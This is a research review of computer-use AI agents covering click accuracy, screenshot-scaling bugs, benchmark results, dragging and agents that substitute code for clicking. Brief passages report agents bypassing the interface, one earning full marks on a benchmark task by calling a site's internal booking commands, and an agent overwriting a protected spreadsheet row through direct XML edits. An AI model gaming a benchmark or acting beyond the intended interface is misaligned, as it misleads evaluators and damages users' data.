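Tests on saved web pages show the same limit. With GPT-4o as planner, replacing SeeClick with UGround raised the share of correctly chosen elements from 32.9% to 46.8%. Upgrading to UGround-V1-7B raised it only to 49.1%, although that model's ScreenSpot score was 13 points higher than UGround's. But the same upgrade raised task success on AndroidWorld by 11 points, so when better grounding stops helping depends on the tasks as well as the planner.

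### Grounding scores and task scores

Wang and colleagues tested their OpenCUA models and several others on grounding and on full tasks. The task scores come from the revised OSWorld with a limit of 100 steps, though the limit may differ for OpenCUA-A3B and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B.

| Model | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.5% | 39.4% | 3.9% |
| OpenCUA-A3B | 48.6% | 28.5% | 19.9% |
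| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | 45.7% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 55.3% | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 57.1% | 38.1% | 27.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 59.6% | 55.3% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 59.2% | 60.8% | 45.0% |

Models with higher grounding scores generally completed more tasks. The models' ranking by tasks completed has a correlation of 0.86 with their ranking on OSWorld-G and 0.68 with their ranking on ScreenSpot-Pro, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues also found that OSWorld-G predicts task completion better, which they attribute to its images coming from the same Ubuntu system as the tasks. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the larger models probably plan better as well as click better.

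The exceptions are more informative. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores almost the same as OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B on OSWorld-G and well above it on ScreenSpot-Pro. Yet OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed about six times as many tasks. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B's training included recordings of people carrying out whole tasks, with written reasoning added to each step. OpenCUA-72B's task completion rate was also ten percentage points higher than OpenCUA-32B's, though it scored no higher on OSWorld-G.

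Savarese and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained two versions of a phone agent, one of which wrote out its reasoning before acting. That version completed 44% of AndroidWorld tasks and the other completed 39%, although their grounding accuracy was about the same.

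## What developers and users report

Anthropic and OpenAI know more about how their agents click than outside researchers do, but they have published almost no numbers on how often the clicks miss. In 2024, their advice to customers described the skills that the model lacked. By late 2026, much of their advice on missed clicks concerned the programs that customers write around the model.

### The first releases

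Anthropic released its computer-use feature in October 2024. To click in the right place, Claude counted how many pixels the cursor had to move horizontally and vertically, and Anthropic described training it to count accurately as "critical". Claude completed only 22.0% of OSWorld tasks, even when allowed extra steps. The release announcement listed scrolling, dragging and zooming, but not clicking, as actions Claude had difficulty with, and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks.

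The tool also came with fixed instructions for the model, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. They included the screen's width and height, and a direction to take another screenshot if, for example, Claude clicked on Firefox and no window opened.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the model behind Operator, which worked from raw pixels and completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks. OpenAI also reported results for several individual tasks, each attempted 10 times. Operator created a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist every time, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only 3 times. It found a concert hall 8 times when the prompt pointed it to the site's filters and gave exact times, and 3 times with a vaguer prompt. In an unfamiliar text editor, it succeeded 4 times. In its notes, OpenAI attributes failures to unfamiliar interfaces and imprecise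 text editing, and doesn't mention missed clicks.

In *Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator*, Qin (2025), an outside tester, gave Operator five tasks from an internal MIT benchmark. It failed all five, but Qin rated its visual grounding as very good and attributed the failures to its poor understanding of how interfaces work. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but Operator's ScreenSpot-v2 scores for text on desktop screens and websites were also high. Misclicks may therefore have stopped being the main problem for some agents as early as January 2025.

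Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on October 7, 2025. Willison (2025) tried a demo hosted by the company Browserbase and reported that the model had solved a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. He later learned that Browserbase's own software had solved it while Gemini was still processing. Users can make the same mistake about clicks, because they see where a click lands but not whether its location came from the model or the software around it.

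### When the software moves the click

Suppose a screen measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and the program around the model shrinks each screenshot to 1,280 by 720 before sending it. A button at (1500, 900) on the screen appears at (1000, 600) in the screenshot, and the model correctly returns (1000, 600). The program should multiply both numbers by 1,920 / 1,280 = 1.5 to get back to (1500, 900). If the developer left out that step, the program clicks (1000, 600) on the real screen, 583 pixels from the button.

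In general, if the program shrinks the screenshot by a factor s and never scales the point back, a click meant for (X, Y) lands at (X/s, Y/s). It misses the intended point by

(1 − 1/s) × √(X² + Y²).

For s = 1.5, that is a third of the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen. Controls near that corner can still work. The program in the example would hit an 80 by 30 pixel button whose centre was at most 120 pixels from the left edge and 45 pixels from the top. An agent with this bug might open the "File" menu and then miss nearly everything else, which looks like bad aim. Orgo, which provides virtual computers for agents, warns that these clicks all land short and that no error message appears.

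On Macs with Retina displays, clicks can land too far down and to the right. Screenshots there often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system. A button at (700, 400) then appears at (1400, 800) in the screenshot, and the click misses if the program doesn't halve those numbers.

Anthropic's own service caused another mismatch. With Anthropic's older tool, the customer declared a display size and the model gave coordinates for that size, but the service shrank oversized screenshots without notice. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot has about 2.07 million pixels, so the model would receive it at roughly 1,430 by 804 and have to give coordinates for the larger size. GPT-4V had the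 same difficulty when Xie and colleagues shrank its screenshots.

Anthropic says this mismatch is the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions, and that shrinking screenshots beforehand helps more than almost any other change. It does not report how much click accuracy improved.

Later versions of the tools make the mistake harder to make. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a version from August 2026 that takes no display size and rejects oversized screenshots with an error. OpenAI's first tool for developers also required a display size, as an example quoted by Willison shows, but the newer one does not. A program that shrinks its screenshots still has to scale the click coordinates back up. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, resizes screenshots itself when it operates a user's computer, reducing the 3,456 by 2,234 pixel screenshot of a 16-inch MacBook Pro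 to about 1,372 by 887.

Scaling errors cause misclicks, but they are not grounding errors, because the model chose the right point in the image it received. A test on still screenshots would score that choice as correct. Someone reviewing a failed run could easily blame the model, and the 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues had no separate category for such bugs. Anthropic recommends drawing the model's predicted clicks on the screenshots to find them. If the predicted click is on the button in the drawing but the real click missed, either the software changed the click's coordinates or the screen changed before the click.

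In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply suggests asking the model for the coordinates of several points whose positions are already known, then using its answers to work out how to convert its coordinates to actual positions.

Some dropdown menus are also missing from screenshots of a web page because the operating system draws them outside the page. An agent that opens one correctly gets a screenshot without the menu and may click again. A reviewer could record this as no-op repetition, although the agent could not have revealed the menu by aiming better or looking at the screenshot more closely. Anthropic recommends using the keyboard or code in these cases.

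A sample program in OpenAI's late-2026 guide includes a safeguard against stale clicks. The program gets the permitted control's position from the browser, checks that the model's point is inside the control, and checks again immediately before clicking in case the page has moved. This works only if the program can already identify the control the model should click.

### Warnings that changed and warnings that stayed

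Anthropic's documentation already listed known limitations in September 2025. The table compares that list with the November 2026 version.

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Beta | Current tool no longer needs a beta setting |
| Coordinates | Claude may make mistakes or invent them | Same warning |
| Screen size | At or below 1280 × 800 for best performance | Similar sizes suggested; avoid sizes above 1920 × 1080 |
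| Zooming in on part of the screen | No such action | On by default |
| Dropdowns and scrollbars | Can be tricky with the mouse; try the keyboard | Same advice |
| Scrolling | More reliable since Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Try Page Down where scrolling has no effect |
| Spreadsheets | Finer mouse control makes selecting cells more reliable | Complex operations may take several attempts |
| Checking results | Claude sometimes assumes that an action worked | Same warning |

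Anthropic kept the warning about coordinates almost word for word, even though the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores rose steeply over the same period. A company has little reason to delete a warning that is still occasionally true, so the warning is weak evidence of how often Claude misclicks. Anthropic called dragging difficult in October 2024 but did not include it among the limitations listed in November 2026.

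In May 2026, Anthropic said that clicks on large and medium controls, such as buttons and input fields, were reliable at suitable resolutions, but that checkboxes, dropdown arrows and system tray icons remained difficult. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is scaled down to 1,280 pixels wide. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels wide, which would leave the checkbox about 11 pixels wide. Anthropic suggests zooming in, enlarging the controls or using keyboard shortcuts. In November, it still listed very small targets as a cause of near misses.

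Anthropic also reported that cutting the screenshot into pieces or drawing a coordinate grid over it did not consistently improve accuracy in its internal tests. Placing the written instruction before the image did improve accuracy, because the model can then use the instruction as it processes the screenshot.

OpenAI and Anthropic recommended different screenshot sizes because their models had different limits. In both cases, the best image was one that the model could receive without further shrinking. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, recommends sending screenshots at full size, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. That limit is enough for a 3,840 by 2,160 screen (about 8.3 million pixels). For customers who need smaller images, OpenAI reports good results at 1,440 by 900 and 1,600 by 900. Anthropic recommended starting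 at 1,280 by 720 for its 4.6 models and at 1,920 by 1,080 for Opus 4.7.

In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6 and had fewer near misses, although Opus was the stronger reasoner. Opus 4.7 roughly caught up with Sonnet 4.6. A model can therefore get better at planning without getting better at clicking. Anthropic gives no misclick rates for any of the three models, so the gap could have been one click in 20 or one in 1,000.

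### "Solved" and "far from solved"

People judged these agents very differently in the second half of 2026. Leon Furze (2026), an author and consultant who writes about AI in education, wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* on September 6 that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". He pointed to the recent releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and to his own regular use of Claude's Chrome extension to manage parts of his website, update course materials and handle business administration. Two years earlier, he had seen Anthropic's first version work only inside a virtual computer with a few applications.

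The opposite verdict comes from Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), which appeared in July. The company gives these grounds:

- The best model completed only 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam.
- Agents often bypassed the interface, for example by sending a hotel booking straight to the website's server. Steelman Labs takes this as a sign that they cannot use interfaces as well as people do.
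- On WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that require quick reactions and mouse control, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models are far behind.
- Agents spend most of their actions on perceiving the screen and operating controls, which leaves less for reasoning and correcting errors.

The benchmark scores were soon out of date. In September, OpenAI reported scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, though the test settings may differ from those used for the July figure. Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score includes partial credit, so it cannot be compared with the 20.6% figure.

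Bypassing the interface is also weaker evidence that an agent would have misclicked than it seems, because the agent might choose code for its speed or because its training favoured it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to operate software by writing code as well as by clicking, and recommends code for GPT-6 Astra. Likewise, the number of actions an agent spends operating controls shows how much it clicks but doesn't show how often it misses.

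WebGames is better evidence of a real weakness, but its tasks require quick reactions, so some of the failures may be stale clicks rather than poor aim, as in Chen and Wang's balloon experiment. Steelman Labs also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it is developing a separate model to control the mouse at human speed.

Furze's evidence has a different weakness, because it comes from one person's regular use and includes no count of failures. Other reports from that week reach similar conclusions, however. In *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*, Kim (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent was "too slow and clumsy" in a test a year earlier, but that Astra handled basic financial spreadsheets with ease. Kim also quotes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder with a commercial interest in Astra, who called its computer use "very accurate, efficient, and reliable".

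It is reasonable to call the problem "solved" for the routine browser work that Furze does, but not for software that keeps running while the agent decides what to do. Neither Furze nor Steelman Labs counted misclicks.

### The missing numbers

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives benchmark scores for computer use but does not break down the remaining failures by cause. OpenAI reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer misclicks could explain some of the time saved, as could faster responses, better plans or more use of code. OpenAI does not separate these effects.

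OpenAI publishes one error rate for computer use, from an internal safety test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate was 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures harmful or unintended outcomes, so an agent could do badly on it without misclicking.

Click error rates in real use would be harder to collect than benchmark scores. In the setup Anthropic describes, the customer's program carries out the click and can report it with a reply as short as "OK". Anthropic's service receives the next screenshot, but not necessarily the point where the program clicked after scaling the coordinates. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to combine the model's output with the customer's log.

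Internal tests don't have this obstacle, because the developer controls both the model and the program around it. Anthropic has compared the click precision of at least three models, so it must have some measure of accuracy, and it could publish the results by target size and screen resolution. It could also report how many misses were caused by the model and how many by scaling. Without these figures, customers can see that the advice has changed but can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from fixes to the software around them.

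## Step-by-step scoring and the clicks that still miss

Developers have not published click error rates, but the OSWorld-Pro benchmark gives a rough upper limit on them. Dong and others at NVIDIA released it in September 2026, and it records whether each action moved the task forward. By this measure, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks were useful, compared with 39.0% of MiniMax M3's.

### How OSWorld-Pro scores a step

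OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. In one task, the agent builds a workbook of quarterly revenue and expenses, writes a report with a table of the workbook's figures, and makes a presentation with the workbook's chart. The tasks need 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and 79 of the tasks run on less common Linux versions or desktops.

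Annotators labelled about 16,800 steps from recorded runs. For each step, they answered four questions:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal possible in this environment?
3. Did the step make progress toward it?
4. Did the step complete it?

There are 67,264 labels in total. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. Suppose the subgoal is to add a slide at the end of a presentation. A click on "New Slide" that creates the slide makes progress and completes the subgoal. If the agent then scrolls through the slides only to confirm that the slide was added, that step makes no progress.

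Labelling one task took a person 5 to 20 hours, so Dong used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to compare models. The judge receives an entire run in one request, including the agent's written reasoning and each screenshot marked to show where the agent acted.

### Progress by type of action

The table shows the share of steps that advanced their subgoal, leaving out steps that served no subgoal or an impossible one. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that was possible.

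| Model | Clicks | Drag and move | Keyboard | Scrolling | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 70.2% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% | 39.3% |
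| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 28.9% |

MiniMax M3 is the clearest case of poor clicking. Its keyboard actions made progress twice as often as its clicks, so bad planning alone probably doesn't explain its failures. In one run it missed the x button while trying to close a window, a basic mistake that Dong rarely saw from the Claude and GPT-5.6 models.

Yet MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld, so a high task score can coexist with poor clicking. One reason is that an agent can try again after a missed click. M3 took 21.2 steps per completed subgoal in OSWorld-Pro, about three times as many as Opus 4.8. Comparing M3's task score with its clicking accuracy is imperfect because the two were measured on different tasks. M3 may click better on the standard Ubuntu desktop that OSWorld uses, since it completed only 10.1% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks with unusual Linux versions and desktops.

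Kimi K3's click score is almost as low, but it is weaker evidence of bad aim because the model did poorly with every type of action. K3 also seems to pack several actions into one step, which then share a single label. Qwen 3.8 27B shows the opposite pattern to M3. Its clicks made progress almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it completed less than half as many tasks.

The share of clicks that made no progress fell from 13.7% with Opus 4.7 to 7.5% with Opus 4.8. If about 60% of each model's steps were clicks, as in the human-labelled runs, Opus 4.7 made about eight unproductive clicks per task and Opus 4.8 about three. Dong suggests that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to use the pointer. But its keyboard actions and scrolling also improved, and it took 67 steps per task, down from 99, so part of the gain probably comes from taking fewer pointless steps. The share of tasks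 completed rose by only one percentage point.

Each model attempted the tasks only once, but Opus 4.8 made roughly 12,000 clicks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a six-point gap.

### From progress to click accuracy

Click accuracy is different from progress, because an accurate click can be useless. An agent looking for a page-margin setting might click the exact centre of the "Insert" menu, as it intended, and not find the setting there. More rarely, a misclick could help, for example by opening a panel that happens to contain the right option.

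If misclicks rarely advance the task, the share of clicks that make no progress is roughly an upper limit on the misclick rate. That limit is 7.5% for Opus 4.8, 13.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 61.0% for MiniMax M3. The true rates could be much lower, because the limit also includes accurate clicks that make no progress, such as opening the wrong menu or repeating a check. Sol missed 23.1% of its targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the targets in OSWorld-Pro are evidently easier to hit.

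The limit also depends on how well the judge recognises progress, which Dong measured with macro-F1. For each answer, yes or no, an F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that answer with how many of the steps that deserve that answer it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, with 100 for perfect agreement. On progress, the judge scored 74.7 and human reviewers 94.1. A judge that always answered yes would score about 41.

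Some of these disagreements are reasonable. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, either answer is defensible. An overly generous judge would make the agents' clicks look more useful than they were, and an overly strict one would make them look less useful. Because the same judge scored every model, a consistent bias would distort the ranking less than the absolute figures. The task scores are more reliable, since the judge reached 94.3 on whether a step completed its subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6.

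### Time spent on impossible subgoals

Some subgoals are impossible, for instance because the menu lacks the option the agent should select. Dong kept these cases to see how long the models would keep trying. The table gives the average number of steps per subgoal.

| Model | Completed | Possible but not completed | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
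| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Most of these models spent longer on impossible subgoals than on possible ones they failed, and each extra step is another chance to misclick.

Opus 4.8 abandoned impossible subgoals much sooner than Opus 4.7, but it also completed fewer of the possible ones, 86.7% compared with 91.0%.

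The judge was poor at recognising impossible subgoals, with a macro-F1 of 61.9 compared with 91.6 for people. It marked 5.1% of steps as having an impossible subgoal, while human annotators marked 15.3%. If the judge labels an impossible subgoal as possible, accurate clicks toward it count against the agent's progress score.

### Dense specialist software

OSWorld-Pro does not sort the useless clicks by cause, but reports on individual runs show where agents still misclick, for example in specialist software with crowded toolbars. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on materials science software. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 25% of the 100 tasks that used ordinary windows and menus. The agents worked from screenshots alone, because older scientific programs often lack a complete accessibility tree.

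The researchers then read runs by ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8, which completed 24% of these tasks. About 30% of the runs they inspected contained at least one grounding error. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs.

In one run, the agent had to show two spectra side by side in Avantage, a program that analyses X-ray measurements of surfaces. Several of Avantage's toolbars contain similar icons. By step 20, the agent had loaded one spectrum, in a window named "Data Grid 14". It kept clicking the wrong icons, each of which opened another data grid, and by step 40 it had 19 data grids. It ran out of steps without ever selecting both spectra.

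Wu and colleagues describe the fault as coordinates that landed on the wrong control. But they also blame the similarity of the icons, so some of these clicks may have been element-selection errors, which more accurate coordinates would not prevent.

The figures imply that about 15% of the inspected runs never recovered from a grounding error. Doubao failed 76% of its attempts, so if the inspected runs were typical, such errors would account for about a fifth of its failures. That is well above the 7.4% in the audit of 150 failed runs. However, Wu and colleagues do not report how many runs they inspected, and newer models may do better.

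More accurate clicking would not have been enough for these programs. JADE, which analyses X-ray diffraction data, opens with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its data file there gets stuck. The researchers normally told the agent to close this dialog first. When they removed their hints about the software, Doubao completed only one of the 20 JADE tasks, down from five.

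### Targets that move

Task 052 of *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the benchmark with longer tasks, shows an example of a stale click. The agent has to select a Deluxe Suite at the Paris hotel Le Meurice on a simulated travel site. A pop-up offering $88 off drifts across the search results, and the agent has to close it before it can click on the hotel. In three consecutive screenshots from one run, the pop-up is at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right. Each time, the agent locates the "Close" button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

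*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) gives a formal definition of this fault. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 if it is not. An action a_k, chosen from screenshot o_k and carried out at time t, is stale when

v(a_k, o_k) > v(a_k, s(t)).

Under this definition, v falls from 1 to 0 between the screenshot and the click. This excludes grounding errors, because a click that was wrong from the start already has v = 0 at the screenshot.

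*OSWORLD 2.0* presents the gap between looking and clicking as a structural limitation of agents that work from separate screenshots, and says more reasoning cannot fix it. More reasoning makes the gap longer, but experiments by Chen and Wang show that software can narrow it without a faster model. They compared three responses to a change that occurs while the model is choosing an action: keep the original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update only the outdated part of the action just before carrying it out. The table shows successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

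| Change on the screen | Keep | Run again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes a button aside | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. With the slowly drifting balloon, a second run turned success into failure because it added several seconds, during which the balloon kept moving. An update took only about a thousandth of a second.

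The pop-up in Task 052 resembles the drifting balloon, since the agent still needs to close it and only the coordinates are out of date. But Chen and Wang wrote a separate update rule for each task. An agent on an unfamiliar site would need software that could recognise and follow any button. Updating coordinates also cannot help when the right action changes. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses after two seconds, and the agent has to make a new decision.

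On Task 052, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 earned full marks by calling the site's internal booking commands, so its score doesn't show whether it could hit the button. Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks, including Task 052, have a continuously changing screen, so moving targets can explain only a small part of the failures. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six and Opus 4.7 two, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus completed none.

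### Dragging

A drag needs two accurate points, one to grab and one to release. If an agent hits each point 95% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right in about 90% of drags (0.95 × 0.95). Its error rate is almost twice as high for drags as for clicks, even if nothing goes wrong between the two points.

The release point of a drag is usually harder to find than the starting point. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) tested agents in Scratch, a programming language for beginners where users snap coloured blocks together. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on its first try in 14 of 60 tasks that each needed a single drag. The models were much better at finding where to grab a block than where to drop it. A block is visible and labelled, but the place to drop it can be a narrow slot or the edge of another block. Newer models may do better.

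Selecting text by dragging takes just as much precision. The agent has to press before the first letter and release after the last, and an error of a few pixels can leave out a character. Spreadsheets have a similar problem. *DragOn* (2026) discusses an OSWorld task in which the agent has to copy a gross profit formula down cells J2 to J10. To do this with the mouse, it has to grab the tiny square at the corner of a cell and release it in the right row.

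The screen can also change during a drag. For example, pulling an object past the bottom of a window may scroll the page and move the intended release point. *ShowUI-π* (2025) argues that dragging and rotating therefore need a continuous path guided by what is on the screen at each moment. Many agents instead choose both end points from a single screenshot and see the result only after releasing the button.

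An agent can correct its aim during a drag if it treats the drag as separate actions: move, press, move while holding, release. *Learn from Move* (2026) compares two runs in which an agent had to drag a blue rectangle. In the first, the pointer landed on the rectangle, and the agent finished in four actions. In the second, the scene shifted after the first move and left the pointer beside the rectangle. The agent moved again before pressing, then moved twice instead of once before releasing, for a total of six actions. Both runs succeeded on the first release. Such corrections add steps, which gives the screen more time to change.

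OSWorld-Pro does not clearly measure how well current agents drag. Its "drag and move" score rose from 41.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 74.3% for Opus 4.8, but this category also includes moving the pointer without holding a button. In the human-labelled runs, such moves made up 2.3% of actions, and the published list of action types adds up to 100% without an entry for drags. Some of these moves may have begun a drag, but others may only have opened a submenu or shown a tooltip, so the rise could have little to do with dragging.

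Tests of dragging have their own scoring problem, because several release points can be equally good. If an agent widens a picture by pulling its right edge, only the horizontal position of the release matters. But *DragOn* accepts only a small box around one release point, so it can count a successful resize as a miss.

Part of the weakness probably comes from a lack of training examples. *Beyond Clicking* (2026) generated 161,000 examples of text dragging and used them to train existing grounding models further. The models became substantially better at selecting text on a new test with 5,333 examples and kept their accuracy on ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G.

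## Agents that click less

Many agents of 2026 run scripts, edit files or press keys for work that people do with a mouse. They have fewer chances to misclick, so misclicks could cause fewer failures even if aim had not improved. Avoiding clicks explains much of the difference between current agents, but it cannot explain the whole decline, because misses also became rarer in tests where the agent has to click.

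### How much of OSWorld needs a mouse

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined all 361 commonly used OSWorld tasks when the best scores were near 70%. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, the agent can use terminal commands and Python scripts for much of the work meant for the graphical interface. Together these groups make up almost half the benchmark.

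One of the terminal tasks is to force-quit a frozen word processor. Another is to install an extension in Visual Studio Code, which a person could do through menus or with a single command. A typical task from the larger group is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A short script can do this and still pass OSWorld's check of the final state.

These shares describe what agents could do. Epoch AI did not measure how often they did it, but it did see Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl, a Python package for editing spreadsheets, in a setup without a code tool. One of the two authors labelled every task, and the other checked a random sample.

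The benchmark has also changed, and if the changes removed obstacles, later agents would look better without having improved. XLANG Lab described its July 2025 revision as mostly changes to the checking scripts, but Epoch AI reports that it also updated most task instructions. Another 10% of instructions have changed since then. About 10% of tasks depend on live data from the internet, and about 10% have serious errors.

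Two later experiments suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of avoidable clicking may be low. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a command-line agent that never saw the screen matched a vision agent's accuracy on OSWorld in half the steps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 using code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. It averaged 65.6% over three runs. Without the screenshot and mouse tools, it scored 66.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

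### Ways to avoid a click

If an agent makes c clicks per task and each misses with probability m, it makes c × m misclicks per task on average. Halving the clicks therefore reduces misclicks as much as halving the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, an agent that makes 20 clicks per task averages one misclick per task, and one that makes two clicks averages one every ten tasks.

**Keyboard shortcuts** replace a series of clicks. *UltraCUA* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour theme in Visual Studio Code. With the mouse, an agent has to click "File", "Preferences" and "Color Theme". Pressing Ctrl+K and then Ctrl+T does the same without any coordinates, although the keystrokes go to the wrong program if another window is active.

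Agents can use scripts in place of repeated clicking. *HybridCUA* (2026) points out that editing text or handling files through the interface can take a long series of clicks even when a short program would do the job, and that one error in the series leads to others.

**Direct file edits** identify the target by name instead of by screen position. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian et al., 2026) compares two ways of entering a sum in a spreadsheet. One agent clicks the point (734, 512) and types the formula, which works only if the right cell is there. The other opens the file with openpyxl and writes the formula to cell B7. The second agent can also check whether the cell already holds a formula or a typed number, which may look identical in a screenshot.

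The accessibility tree similarly lets agents use buttons and menus without locating them in a screenshot. When GPT-5.4 had the tree and instructions on how to use Wang and colleagues' system well, it sent only 1.97 inputs per task through the screenshot-based tool.

**Batching several actions into one step** is a weaker protection. The actions run without waiting for the model between them, so the screen has less time to change, but batching doesn't necessarily reduce clicking. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, it cut Claude Opus 4.7's steps per task from 318 to 161, while tool calls rose from 318 to 597. The agent therefore had more chances to misclick, and because it looked at the screen less often, it had fewer chances to notice a mistake.

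Software can reduce that risk. Before each mouse action, Wang and colleagues' system checks whether the arrangement of windows has changed since the last screenshot. If so, the system blocks the action and returns a new screenshot.

### How current agents divide their work

Developers now train agents to combine clicking with code. *OS-Helix* (2026) treats the two as ways of changing the same files and settings, and *CUA-Master* (2026) lets an agent alternate between mouse actions and terminal commands within a task.

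Models differ in how they divide the work. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces or files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the graphical interface. The exact split is uncertain. An appendix labels each run by its main strategy, which was code in 71.3% of GPT-5.5's runs and 13.9% of Opus 4.7's. Another 47.2% of Opus 4.7's runs were labelled as mixed. GPT-5.5 produced these labels, including those for its own runs, and people then verified them.

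Across the models, clicks were still the most common action, at 27.4% of the total. Terminal commands made up 24.7%, hotkeys 14.0% and waiting 13.9%.

However, counting terminal commands can exaggerate how much an agent avoids the graphical interface, because some commands operate that interface. When Li and colleagues broke down GPT-5.5's tool calls on their benchmark, they found that it often used the terminal to take screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. Counting these calls as interface use raised the interface's share from 33.9% to 62.9%.

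*OSWORLD 2.0* also labels the runs that had grounding problems, a category that includes misreading the screen as well as misclicking.

| Model | Runs with human-style interface use | Runs mixing interface and code | Runs with a grounding problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 43.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.6% | 69.4% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 77.8% | 52.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 67.6% | 76.9% | 61.1% |

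GPT-5.5 had grounding problems in less than half as many runs as Opus 4.7, but it also used the interface in far fewer. It did so in at least 47 of its 108 runs, compared with at least 87 for Opus 4.7. If no other runs used the interface and all the grounding problems occurred in these, they affected 47% of GPT-5.5's interface runs and 57% of Opus 4.7's. Most of GPT-5.5's apparent advantage could then come from using the interface less.

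### What replaces the misclick

An agent that edits a file directly can damage it in ways that a person using the program would probably avoid. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to add approved purchases to an order form, following rules that a manager posts in a team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML, the text format that stores its contents, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible interface and left the workbook's structure intact, but it missed one approval.

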